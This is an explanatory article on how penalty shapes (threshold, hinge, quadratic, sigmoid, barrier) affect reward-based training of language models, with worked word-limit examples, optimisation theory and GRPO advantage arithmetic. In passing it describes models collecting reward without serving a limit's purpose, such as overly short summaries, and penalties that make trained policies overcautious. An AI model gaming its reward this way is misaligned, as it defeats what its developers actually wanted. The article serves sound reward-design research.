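# Threshold and smooth penalties in reward design for language models

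## What is a penalty shape, and why does it matter?

Developers train language models partly by reward. A model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When answers have to obey a rule, such as a word limit or a ban on certain content, the developer must make the rule part of the score. This is usually done with a penalty, an amount subtracted from the score when an answer breaks the rule. The penalty shape is the curve that relates how far an answer breaks the rule to how much its score drops.

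Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words, and the model returns 99, 101 or 160 words. The word limit is the constraint, which is the requirement the output must meet. The violation size is how far the output exceeds the limit, which is 0, 1 and 60 words in these three cases. The 101-word summary is near-compliant because it breaks the constraint by a small amount. A reader would hardly notice the difference between 99 and 101 words, but would certainly notice 160.

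The table gives the loss for each summary under four common shapes. L is the length in words and v is the violation size, max(0, L − 100). Losses are in reward points, and a perfect summary earns 1 point before any penalty. The weights are only illustrative.

| Penalty | Formula | 99 words | 101 words | 160 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if v > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | v / 50 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
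| Quadratic | (v / 50)² | 0 | 0.0004 | 1.44 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−(L − 100) / 5)) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

A threshold penalty, also called a step penalty, is a fixed loss that applies as soon as the output crosses the limit, so an output one word over is penalized as much as one sixty words over. The other three are graded penalties, whose loss grows with the violation. A hinge penalty is zero up to the limit and then rises in a straight line, here by 0.02 points a word. A quadratic penalty grows with the square of the violation, so the loss is tiny for small violations but becomes 3,600 times as large when the excess is sixty times as large. A sigmoid penalty follows an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the limit and levels off on either side.

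The sigmoid also penalizes compliant outputs, such as the 99-word answer that loses 0.45 points. *Safety Game* (2025), a paper on picking safe answers from a model whose inner workings are hidden, adopts a sigmoid partly for this reason. Because the penalty begins below the cap on risk, it discourages cap-hugging, which means settling exactly at the limit with no safety margin. The drawback is that an answer slightly over the cap can still win if the rest of its score is high enough.

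The shape matters because training works on differences in reward. The threshold penalty is the same at 101 words as at 160, while the quadratic penalty barely changes between 99 words and 101. The shape therefore affects both which output scores highest and which improvements the training algorithm can detect along the way.

### Jumps, kinks and smooth curves

Under the threshold penalty, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. Under the hinge, the loss rises continuously from zero, but it has a kink where the slope changes abruptly from flat to 0.02 points a word. The quadratic and the sigmoid have neither a jump nor a kink, so only they are smooth in the strict sense.

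Optimisation theory uses "smooth" in a strict sense. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* classes the hinge as a "nonsmooth" penalty, and adds that even the quadratic is not perfectly smooth when the constraint is a one-sided limit, because its second derivative jumps at the limit. Much of the literature on language models uses the term more loosely, calling every graded penalty smooth or soft. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural design, uses a "soft overlong penalty" adapted from an earlier training method called DAPO. The penalty is zero until the text comes within a set window of the maximum length, rises in a straight line to 1 across that window, and stays at 1 beyond the maximum. The curve therefore has a kink at each end of the window, and beyond the maximum it is as flat as a threshold penalty. With a maximum of 100 words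 and a window of 20, a 99-word summary would lose 0.95 points, and summaries of 101 and 160 words would each lose 1 point.

A smooth penalty can differ very little from a kinked one. The softplus function is a standard way to round off a kink, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), a theoretical paper on training from preferences, uses it to relax a hard constraint. Softplus replaces the hinge, max(0, x), with (1/τ) log(1 + e^(τx)), which always lies above the hinge and approaches it as τ grows. If x is the excess in words and τ is 1, the 99-word summary is penalized as if it were 0.31 words over the limit, the 101-word summary as if it were 1.31 words over, and the 160-word summary as if it were 60 over. The two curves are never more than 0.7 words apart.

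A smooth curve can also approximate a jump. If the designer shrinks the sigmoid's width from 5 words to 0.1, a 99-word summary loses almost nothing and a 101-word summary loses almost the full point. A summary of exactly 100 words still loses half a point, because the curve is centred on the limit. Moving the centre to 100.5 words brings the sigmoid within a hundredth of a point of the threshold at every whole number of words. The change in loss from 100 to 101 words is a more useful measure than the name of the curve. In the table, it is 1 point for the threshold, 0.05 for the sigmoid, 0.02 for the hinge and 0.0004 for the quadratic.

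The choice between penalising the fact of a breach and penalising its amount is much older than language models. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, traces penalty functions to the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s. The most common form in that survey raises the excess over the limit to the power 1 (the hinge) or 2 (the quadratic). The survey also cites a guideline from Richardson and colleagues that penalties based on the distance from compliance perform better than those that only count broken constraints.

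That guideline comes from evolutionary algorithms, which breed candidate solutions by selection and mutation, so it gives us only a reason to expect something similar in language models. One case in the survey suggests a mechanism. A method that only counted broken constraints could not get started on one problem, because every candidate in the first generation broke constraints and they all scored about the same. Its designer had to supply a starting population from a separate run.

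### How a score changes a model

A reward is a single number that measures how desirable an output is. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error so that its outputs earn more reward on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. At first, it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because doing so earns more reward.

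With a language model, a round usually consists of one prompt and one finished output, with a single reward for the entire text. Under the hinge, an otherwise perfect summary of 160 words scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, but that score alone doesn't identify the sixty surplus words as the cause. The algorithm can pick up the connection only from many outputs and their scores. It uses the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than the others in the comparison. Lambert explains that a positive advantage makes an output more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

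Many experiments on penalty shape use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group therefore contributes almost nothing to training when nearly all its outputs score the same, no matter how many of them are wrong.

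The grader is whatever assigns the score. For a word limit it can be a few lines of code that count words, and for a programming task it can be a set of tests. Qualities such as clarity or tone need a judge, either a language model instructed to mark the output or a reward model, which is trained specifically to score outputs. Some systems combine different kinds of grader. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) divides the constraints in an instruction into "hard" and "soft" ones and scores the soft ones with a reward model, which returns the probability that the output satisfies each. "Soft" here describes the kind of requirement, not the shape of a penalty.

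Reward models usually learn from preference comparisons. A person or another AI system chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that predict those choices. In the usual formula, as Lambert sets it out, the probability that output i is preferred to output j is σ(r_i − r_j), where r is an output's score and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the sigmoid penalty. Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an output that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding 10 points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

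Training starts from a model that already writes well, and optimizing for reward alone can make its writing worse. Developers therefore often subtract a second term from the reward, β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. If the starting model tends to write 130-word summaries, this term works against the word limit, and a weak length penalty may not outweigh it. Lambert reports that the term has become less common as training has moved towards tasks with checkable answers, and that many projects on reasoning models omit it.

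### Every output, or only the average

A constraint can apply to each output separately or to the average over many. For example, two summaries of 60 and 140 words have an average length of 100 words, so with a 100-word limit, a hinge on the average length gives no loss. The same hinge applied to each summary gives violations of 0 and 40 words, an average of 20, because the short summary no longer offsets the long one.

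The distinction is easy to miss in work on safety, where the formulas often contain an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) limits the expected cost of a model's outputs, where cost measures harmfulness, and applies a hinge to the amount by which that expectation exceeds the limit. It rejects enforcing the limit on every sample because this would mean optimising against the single worst response anywhere, which it regards as brittle. It also criticises rival methods that adjust the penalty's weight during training, because they guarantee compliance only on average. An average is a sensible target for a budget, such as total computing cost, but a poor description of a rule that a single bad output can break with serious results.

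### Real limits and limits that stand in for something else

At some limits, the value of the output really does drop sharply. If another program has to read the output as a file in a fixed format, one missing bracket can make the parser, the component that reads the file, reject all of it, so a nearly valid file is worth no more to that program than gibberish. The maximum output length in training is also a real limit, since generation stops there whether or not the model has finished. Even when a limit is real, the developer does not have to use a step penalty. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from Mistral, applies a "soft" length penalty before the hard cutoff to signal that the cutoff is near.

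Other limits approximate a preference that is a matter of degree. Someone who asks for at most 100 words often just wants a short summary, and one extra word makes little difference. Designers tend to build some slack into such limits. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) lets an output run 5 words longer than a human-written reference before any length penalty applies, then multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the excess grows. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) takes a reference length from the successful outputs in the same group instead of using a fixed limit. It tolerates a set excess over that length, then deducts more reward as the output gets longer, up to a maximum. Developers can tune the shape of this penalty through an exponent that controls how steeply the deduction rises.

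When a limit is a stand-in for what the designer wants, compliance alone can be a poor goal. In *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions in learning Prompt-based Length Control*, Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025) observe that a model can satisfy "within 100 words" with a 30-word summary, although about 90 words would often keep more of the content. Two of the four rewards they compare therefore also fall when a summary is far too short. With their settings, the exponential version gives the full 1 point to any length from 90 to 100 words, 0.99 to 101 words and 0.55 to 160. A 30-word summary earns 0.74, the same as a 130-word one.

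So a summary that obeys the limit can score well below one that exceeds it by a word. That ranking is reasonable if the user wanted something brief but complete, but not if the text had to fit a form that rejects anything over 100 words. The instruction and the word count are the same in both cases, so the developer has to know which kind of limit it is before choosing a curve.

### What a comparison of shapes has to settle

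A developer choosing between penalty shapes wants to know which one brings more outputs within the limit, how much quality those outputs lose, and how easily a model can collect reward without serving the limit's purpose. The effect of shape is hard to isolate in experiments because changing the shape usually changes the size of the penalty too.

The weights in the table make all four penalties subtract about 1 point at 50 words over. Suppose a researcher matched the threshold, the hinge and the quadratic at one word over instead. The 160-word summary would still lose 1 point under the threshold, but it would lose 60 under the hinge and 3,600 under the quadratic. A model trained with the hinge or the quadratic would then face a much larger penalty as well as a differently shaped one. Studies comparing threshold and smooth penalties can differ in how they match the weights, in their training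 algorithms and in the quality of their graders. Any of these differences may contribute more to one shape's better results than the shape itself.

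## Where does the highest-scoring output lie under each shape?

A limit needs a penalty only if breaking it would otherwise earn reward. Suppose a longer summary scores higher because it keeps more of the content. Each word adds 0.01 points up to 160 words, and further words add nothing. With no penalty, the best length is 160 words, and that summary beats the 100-word one by 0.6 points. How far a penalty moves the best length depends on the penalty's shape and size.

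The table shows the best length under each shape at two sizes. Scores are relative to a 100-word summary before any penalty, and v is again the number of words over the limit.

| Penalty | Size | Best length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, r × v² | r = 0.0005 | 110 words | +0.05 |
| Quadratic, r × v² | r = 0.005 | 101 words | +0.005 |
| Hinge | 0.009 a word | 160 words | +0.06 |
| Hinge | 0.011 a word | 100 words | 0 |
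| Threshold | 0.5 | 160 words | +0.10 |
| Threshold | 0.7 | 100 words | 0 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 0.2 | height 0.5 | 160 words | +0.10 |
| Sigmoid, steepness 0.2 | height 1 | about 86 words | −0.20 |

All of these results come from comparing the slopes of the reward and the penalty. Adding a word raises the score as long as it adds more to the reward than to the penalty.

Under the quadratic penalty, a summary v words over the limit scores 0.01v − rv² more than one at the limit. Each extra word adds 0.01, while the penalty rises at a rate of 2rv, which starts at zero and grows. The score peaks where the two rates are equal, at v = 0.01/(2r), which is 10 words for r = 0.0005 and 1 word for r = 0.005. In the first case, the ten extra words add 0.10 points and the penalty subtracts 0.05, a net gain of 0.05. The overshoot is inversely proportional to r, but no finite r makes it zero, because the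 penalty's rate of increase at the limit is zero, below the 0.01 gained per word.

A summary can only run over the limit by whole words, so once r exceeds 0.01, the penalty for the first extra word is larger than the reward it adds, and 100 words scores highest. This reasoning doesn't apply to a quantity that varies continuously, such as a harmfulness score, because it has no smallest step.

Each of the 60 words raises the score if the hinge penalty is below 0.01 per word and lowers it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 0.01, all lengths from 100 to 160 words score the same.

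Under a threshold, a model that crosses the limit scores highest at 160 words, never at 101. The penalty has to exceed the full 0.6 points to keep the highest-scoring output within the limit.

The sigmoid is steepest at the limit, where its slope is its height times its steepness divided by 4. With a height of 0.5 and a steepness of 0.2, the slope there is 0.025 points a word, more than the 0.01 that each word adds to the score. But the slope stays above 0.01 only within about 10 words of the limit on either side. The score therefore rises up to about 90 words, falls until about 110, and then rises again because the penalty has flattened out. It is −0.16 at 90 words, −0.34 at 110 and +0.10 at 160. The 90-word summary is only a local best, scoring higher than summaries of similar length but lower than the 160-word one. As the height increases, this local best shifts to a slightly shorter length,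 and it becomes the overall best only when the height exceeds about 0.78. A threshold needs a height of only 0.6, because under the sigmoid the compliant summary is shorter than the limit and still incurs a little of the penalty.

### Why the slope at the limit matters

One more word at the limit would earn 0.01 points. Optimisation theorists call this the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise if the developer relaxed the limit slightly. According to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a quadratic penalty leaves a violation of roughly the multiplier divided by the penalty's coefficient (2r in the word example).

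A penalty is exact if, at some finite coefficient, the best point of the penalized problem is the solution of the original constrained problem. The hinge is exact if its slope exceeds the multiplier. With several constraints, a single shared slope must exceed the largest multiplier. The textbook compares the two shapes on a problem whose solution is (−1, −1). A quadratic penalty with a coefficient of 1 gives a point near (−1.1, −1.1), while a penalty proportional to the size of the violation gives exactly (−1, −1) for any coefficient above 0.5.

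The textbook also proves that exact penalties of this kind need a kink. A penalty that is never negative and is zero when the output complies has its lowest value at the limit. If the curve is smooth, its slope there must be zero, so the total score has the same slope at the limit as the reward alone. If the reward is still rising at that point, as it is in the word example, crossing the limit by a small enough amount always raises the score.

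The penalty's shape further past the limit does not affect this argument. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, prove exactness for a family of penalties whose slope just past the limit is positive and finite. One member is the violation plus its square. A developer could subtract 0.011v + 0.0005v². The best length would still be 100 words, as with the hinge, but a 60-word violation would lower the score by 2.46 points instead of 0.66.

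*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) gives a more general test. It takes the ratio of the reward gained by a small violation to the penalty before its coefficient is applied, as the violation shrinks towards zero. The penalty is exact near the solution if and only if this ratio stays bounded, and the ratio's upper limit is the smallest coefficient that works. For the hinge, the ratio is 0.01v/v = 0.01. For the quadratic, it is 0.01v/v², which grows without bound. For a threshold, it is 0.01v/1, which goes to zero, so even a tiny threshold penalty makes a 100-word summary score higher than slightly longer ones. The threshold penalty has to be large only to rule out much longer summaries.

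If a smooth penalty is zero for every compliant output, its slope is zero at the limit, so going slightly over the limit raises the score. The hinge avoids this problem even though it is also graded. Smooth penalties can avoid it too if they penalize compliant outputs, as the sigmoid and softplus (a rounded hinge) do, because their slope is already positive at the limit. For example, if softplus's slope levels off at 0.02 points a word, its slope at the limit is half that, which matches the 0.01 points that each word adds, and the best length is 100 words.

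One technical exception is a more elaborate smooth penalty that depends on more than the violation alone. *Smooth exact penalty functions II* (2018) proves that this penalty is exact whenever the standard kinked penalty is, but it needs a larger coefficient, which grows roughly as the square of the one the kinked penalty needs.

### When the hinge's guarantee holds

Most of these theorems are local, meaning they compare the solution only with nearby points. Han and Mangasarian assume that the solution is strictly better than nearby points that meet the constraints, and that it satisfies a regularity condition called a constraint qualification. For upper limits, this condition means that some small change to the solution would lower every quantity that is at its limit. A single maximum word count satisfies it, since deleting a word lowers the count. A maximum of 100 words combined with a minimum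 of 100 does not, because any change in length breaks one of the two limits.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the guarantee covers all points, near and far, when the reward is concave (has constant or diminishing returns), the constraint is convex, and some point lies strictly inside the limit. Any slope above the multiplier then gives exactly the same best points as the original problem.

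The rewards of real outputs may not rise so evenly with length. Suppose that a summary 50 words over the limit has room for a worked example, which earns 0.4 points on top of the usual 0.01 a word. With a hinge penalty of 0.015 a word, a 100-word summary still scores higher than a 101-word one, but the 150-word summary scores higher than both because it gains 0.9 points and loses only 0.75. To prevent this, the slope has to exceed the largest average gain per extra word, here 0.9/50 = 0.018, not just the gain from the first extra word.

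A small example in *Position*, by Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), shows how much the shape of a penalty can change the best output. The task is to minimise cos x for an angle between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. Ramirez and colleagues add a fixed multiple of sin x to cos x, which penalises all of sin x and not only the part above the limit. No multiple gives 30°, because below 1 the best angle is 90°, which breaks the limit, and above 1 it is 0°, which gives up far more of the objective than the limit requires. A hinge on the excess does give 30°, but only if its slope is above about 1.73, three times the Lagrange multiplier of 0.58 at that solution.

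The same failure occurs in the word example if a developer penalizes every word in the summary instead of only the words over 100. If the penalty per word is below 0.01, a 160-word summary scores highest, and if it is above 0.01, an empty page does. Ramirez and colleagues criticize such weighted sums but explicitly exempt penalties on the violation alone.

The same restriction applies to proofs about training. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that a sufficiently large hinge penalty has the same optimal policies as the constrained problem it replaces. The proof requires the constrained solution to also be the best point of the Lagrange function, which penalizes the constraint at a rate equal to the multiplier. Convexity ensures this, but neural networks are not convex, and the cosine example shows that the requirement can fail without convexity.

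*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a cruder bound that does not require knowing the multiplier. At the best policy, the penalty for a violation cannot exceed the reward gained from it. If the reward is at most R_max in size, a hinge coefficient of R_max/ε therefore keeps the violation within ε. In the word example, the reward is at most 1.6 points, including the 1 point for a perfect 100-word summary. Guaranteeing an overshoot of at most one word would therefore require a slope of 1.6 points per word, 160 times the 0.01 that the exact result needs. The paper's experiments use a fixed, moderate coefficient that is not based on R_max, so the theorem does not certify the trained models. The evidence for those models comes from tests with different coefficients.

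### Penalties that act before the limit

A barrier function is a penalty that is finite for outputs strictly inside the limit and grows to infinity as they approach it. *IPO* (2019), a method for training policies under constraints, uses a logarithmic barrier. It adds log(m)/t to the reward, where m is the remaining margin and t sets how closely the barrier approximates a hard limit.

In the word example, a summary m words under the limit loses 0.01m points of content and gains log(m)/t from the barrier, so the best margin is 100/t words. The two values that *IPO* plots, t = 20 and t = 50, would put the best summary at 95 and 98 words. The quadratic penalty's best length approaches 100 from above as r grows, and the barrier's approaches it from below as t grows. A barrier leaves a safety margin, while an effective hinge or threshold puts the best summary right at the limit in this example.

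However, a barrier has no finite value at or beyond the limit. If the model starts out writing 130-word summaries, the logarithm of its margin is undefined, so the formula cannot score 120-word summaries higher. *IPO* applies the barrier to the average of the constrained quantity over the policy's outputs, not to each output. If every output must obey the rule, the developer needs a model that already complies, or another penalty to make it comply.

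### The cost of a large coefficient

Raising the coefficient r from 0.0005 to 0.005 reduces the best overshoot from 10 words to 1, but it also raises the loss at 60 words over from 1.8 points to 18. The differences in content that the developer also wants the model to learn are still worth only a few hundredths of a point.

Optimisation theorists call the resulting problem ill-conditioning. The score curves very sharply in the directions that change the violation but stays gently curved in the others, so a step small enough for the sharp directions is far too small for the rest. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* therefore describes raising the coefficient in stages, by a factor of 1.5 when the current problem took a lot of computation to solve and perhaps 10 when it took little. For the hinge, it suggests a coefficient modestly above the multiplier, since too large a coefficient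 also makes the problem harder to solve.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly multiplies its penalty factor by a constant whenever the overall violation is greater than 1 divided by the current factor. It caps the factor to keep the gradients, which set the size of the training updates, from exploding. The method also adjusts multipliers during training, which reduces the need for a very large factor.

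Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) report in *CSPO* that penalty methods in safe reinforcement learning need carefully tuned and often large factors, and that policies are otherwise either too cautious or keep breaking the limit. The theory predicts repeated violations when the hinge is too weak. Overcaution is more surprising, because in the word example 100 words stays the best length however steep the hinge becomes. It has to come from something the simple calculation leaves out, possibly an imprecise grader.

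### Noisy measurement

Suppose the grader misjudges each output by a random amount, and its chance of judging a summary to be over the limit follows an S-curve. The chance is 12% at 90 words, 50% at 100 and 88% at 110. A program can count words exactly, but a model that estimates how harmful an answer is may well make random errors like these.

The average loss from a threshold penalty is then the penalty's size times this chance, so it follows a sigmoid. A threshold penalty of 0.5 points gives the same average scores as the sigmoid of height 0.5, with a local maximum near 90 words and a higher score at 160. A threshold penalty of 1 point puts the best length at about 86 words. Noise therefore smooths the threshold and can push the model well below the limit.

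With a hinge and a noisy grader, the average added penalty for an extra word is the slope times the chance that the grader measures the summary as over the limit. A slope of 0.011 now gives a best length of about 111 words instead of 100. A slope of 0.02 gives exactly 100, and a slope of 0.04 gives about 94. So a steep hinge produces overcautious outputs when the grader is noisy, though it would not with a perfect grader.

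Economists worked out the same problem for legal penalties. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model firms that do not know exactly where a court will set the standard. If damages jump at the standard, firms may comply too much or too little. If damages start from zero and rise with the harm beyond the standard, firms comply too little because they might escape liability. Dividing these damages by the probability of liability at the desired behaviour corrects this. A probability of one half doubles the damages, which turns a hinge slope of 0.01 into the 0.02 found above.

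Calfee and Craswell's remedy for a fixed fine transfers less well. They set the fine at the marginal harm divided by the rate at which the probability of punishment rises. In the word example, this gives 0.01/0.05, or 0.2 points. But they assume that each further step brings a smaller benefit, while here every word up to 160 earns the same. With a threshold penalty of 0.2 points, the score levels off momentarily at 100 words, then rises again to its maximum at 160.

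### Unknown gains and many prompts

All of these calculations assume that each extra word earns 0.01 points, but a developer seldom knows the true figure. The effect of a wrong guess depends on the penalty's shape. If each extra word earns 0.02 points instead, the quadratic with r = 0.0005 gives an overshoot of 20 words rather than 10. A hinge of 0.015 a word, which looked comfortably strong against a gain of 0.01, gives the full 60. Diminishing returns reduce the hinge's overshoot. If the first extra word earns 0.02 and the gain falls steadily to zero at the sixtieth, the same hinge gives an overshoot of 15 words.

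An advantage of the hinge, though, is that the developer needs only an upper bound on the gain. With a weighted sum, the developer has to choose the coefficient more precisely. Ramirez and colleagues describe a case where half of a network's parameters had to be removed, and finding a suitable coefficient took seven complete training runs.

Training usually uses one coefficient for many prompts. The table shows the best overshoot for three prompts where extra words add different amounts of reward, again considering overshoots of up to 60 words.

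| Gain per extra word | Quadratic, r = 0.0005 | Hinge, 0.02 a word | Threshold, 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2 words | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10 words | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 30 words | 60 words | 60 words |

The quadratic penalty spreads violations over all three prompts, while the hinge and the threshold concentrate them in the prompt where extra words are worth most. Average overshoot can hide this difference. It is lower under the quadratic (14 words, compared with 20 under each of the others), even though all three summaries exceed the limit under the quadratic and only one does under the hinge or the threshold.

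Raising the coefficient until every prompt complies can make giving up the highest-scoring choice on tasks that need longer answers. *PACE* (2026), a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models, analyses a penalty proportional to the whole length of an answer. A correct answer earns 1 point minus the coefficient times its length, and giving up at once earns about 0. Solving a problem therefore scores higher than giving up only if the coefficient is below 1 divided by the length the solution needs. For a problem that takes 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that limit is 0.00025 per token, while for one that takes 200 tokens it is 0.005. At the lower rate, 200 unnecessary tokens on the easy problem reduce the score by only 0.05 points. *PACE* therefore raises the coefficient for problems the model solves more often. *CODA* (2026) makes the same criticism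 of a uniform length penalty based on a sigmoid, which may be too weak for easy questions and too strong for hard ones.

A hinge penalty that starts at 100 words can also make a short wrong answer outscore a longer correct one. If the correct answer needs 150 words and earns 1 point, and a wrong answer earns 0, this happens when the slope exceeds 0.02 points per word. That ranking is right only if no answer over 100 words is usable.

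Outputs may also not lie where the calculation predicts. Tax data show how a large population of people responds to jumps and kinks. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied income tax in Pakistan, where the bill jumped when a person entered a higher bracket because the higher rate applied to their whole income. Taxpayers clustered just below the cutoffs, and fewer than expected had incomes just above them, as the theory of a threshold penalty predicts. But in the range where people could have kept more money by earning less, about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed did not respond. When a 2008 reform gave wage earners a schedule with kinks instead of jumps, the clustering at the old cutoffs disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant clustering at the new kinks.

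They attribute much of the inertia to people misunderstanding the tax or not knowing about it, which has no direct counterpart in training. But incentives near a kink can also be weak in training. With a hinge penalty of 0.011 per word, for example, a summary five words over the limit scores only 0.005 points less than one that complies.

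## What does a training algorithm learn from a step and from a slope?

A jump in the penalty does not prevent a model from learning, because training never uses the slope of the penalty curve. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, θ. Write π_θ(y) for the resulting probability of output y, and R(y) for its reward. The expected reward, and its gradient (the change in θ that raises it fastest), are

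J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y)

∇J(θ) = E[R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)]

A small change in θ changes every output's probability slightly, so the expected reward varies smoothly even if the grader's score drops by a whole point between 100 words and 101. The gradient of the expected reward is an average over outputs y, in which the reward is just a number multiplying ∇ log π_θ(y), the direction that makes y more likely. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO estimate this average from sampled outputs.

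The estimate can still be very noisy. Suppose the lengths of a model's summaries follow a bell curve with an average of 123 words and a standard deviation of 10, and training can only shift the average. About 1% of the summaries meet a 100-word limit. The algorithm needs about 90 sampled outputs with a threshold penalty, but about 2 with a hinge, before the signal is as large as the random error in its estimate. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it scales the signal and the error equally.

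If the average is 100 words, half the summaries comply and the comparison reverses, with the threshold needing only one output and the hinge about three. The threshold's weakness therefore comes from the rarity of compliant outputs rather than the jump itself.

### Groups without signal

GRPO calculates the advantage of output i from the rewards in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

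Under a threshold penalty, with all else equal, a group contains only two different rewards. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a passing output has an advantage of √(fails/passes). If one output in eight passes, it gets √7, or about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. The size of the penalty cancels out, so penalties of 1 point and 100 points give the same advantages.

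If all eight outputs break the limit, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no learning signal. With a 1% chance of compliance per output, this happens in 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, of groups, and only about 7.7% contain both outcomes. In groups of 16, about 15% do. Doubling the group size doesn't produce compliant outputs any faster, though. About 100 of every 10,000 outputs comply either way, which gives about 97 mixed groups of 8 or 93 mixed groups of 16.

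Groups in which every output complies give no signal either. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the usual diagnostics miss both cases, because loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates do nothing. *ExTra* (2026) notes that if training includes a KL term, only that term still acts on such a group, so it pulls the model back towards its starting point. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the GRPO gradient is largest at a 50% success rate, where more than 99% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures.

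### When every output breaks the rule

A graded penalty gives a training signal even when no output meets the limit. Suppose four summaries are 5, 10, 20 and 40 words over the limit, with a linear penalty and otherwise equal rewards. Their average excess is 18.75 words and the standard deviation is 13.4, so GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.03, +0.65, −0.09 and −1.59. This makes the first two summaries more likely, although both are over the limit.

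*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, because of how GRPO defines an advantage, the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Whenever rewards differ, some output must therefore get a positive advantage. This is often useful for a word limit, since reinforcing the shorter summaries moves the model towards compliance. But under a ban on harmful detail, if all four answers in a group are forbidden, GRPO still trains the model towards the least harmful one.

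A quadratic penalty reinforces even more of the violations here. The advantages become +0.80, +0.68, +0.21 and −1.69, because the 40-word excess raises the average penalty so much that even the 20-word excess is penalized less than average.

Multiplying the linear penalty's coefficient by ten multiplies the differences in reward and their standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. The same cancellation strengthens very weak incentives. If each extra word earns 0.01 points and the hinge deducts 0.011, each word over the limit lowers the total reward by only 0.001 points, but GRPO gives these four summaries the same advantages as it would with a penalty hundreds of times larger. If the hinge deducts 0.009 points a word instead, all four advantages change sign.

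Small grading errors grow in the same way. With the 0.011 hinge, the summaries that are 5 and 40 words over differ by only 0.035 points, so a judge whose scores vary by 0.05 could easily reverse their order. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, dividing by their spread turns minor differences into large advantages, which *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) calls low-variance amplification.

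The coefficient matters again when another reward varies within the group. Suppose a checker also gives 1 point to each accurate summary. The table shows the advantages for the same four summaries.

| Words over | Accurate? | Penalty alone, any coefficient | Both rewards, 0.01 a word | Both rewards, 0.1 a word | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | +1.03 | −0.80 | +0.73 | +0.03 |
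| 10 | Yes | +0.65 | +1.30 | +1.15 | +1.65 |
| 20 | No | −0.09 | −1.13 | −0.52 | −1.09 |
| 40 | Yes | −1.59 | +0.63 | −1.36 | −0.59 |

Raising the coefficient tenfold changes the advantage of the longest summary from +0.63 to −1.36, but it doesn't make the penalty ten times as influential. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that a penalty's effective weight is its coefficient times the standard deviation of the violations, divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Here, that weight rises from 0.30 to 1.12, while the weight of accuracy falls from 1.10 to 0.42. Changing one coefficient therefore changes the influence of every other reward, by an amount that differs from group to group.

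When one output complies with the limit, the linear penalty still gives positive advantages to outputs slightly over it. If a 100-word summary is added to the original four, with accuracy equal again, it gets an advantage of +1.06, and the summaries 5 and 10 words over get +0.71 and +0.35. Under a threshold penalty, the compliant summary gets +2 and the other four get −0.5 each.

If three outputs comply and one doesn't, the shape of the penalty doesn't matter, provided it is zero within the limit. The three get +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, whether the fourth is 1 word over or 60, because normalization removes the size of the gap when a group has only two distinct rewards.

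### Normalising over the whole batch

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers one remedy, which is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts. Suppose a second prompt produces summaries that are 1, 2, 3 and 4 words over the limit. GRPO gives the shortest of them an advantage of +1.34, more than it gives any summary from the first prompt. With a shared standard deviation, the second group's advantages shrink to between +0.16 and −0.16, while the first group's range from +1.45 to −2.23. Large differences in violation size now produce larger updates than small ones. A penalty coefficient common to the whole batch still cancels if nothing else in the reward varies.

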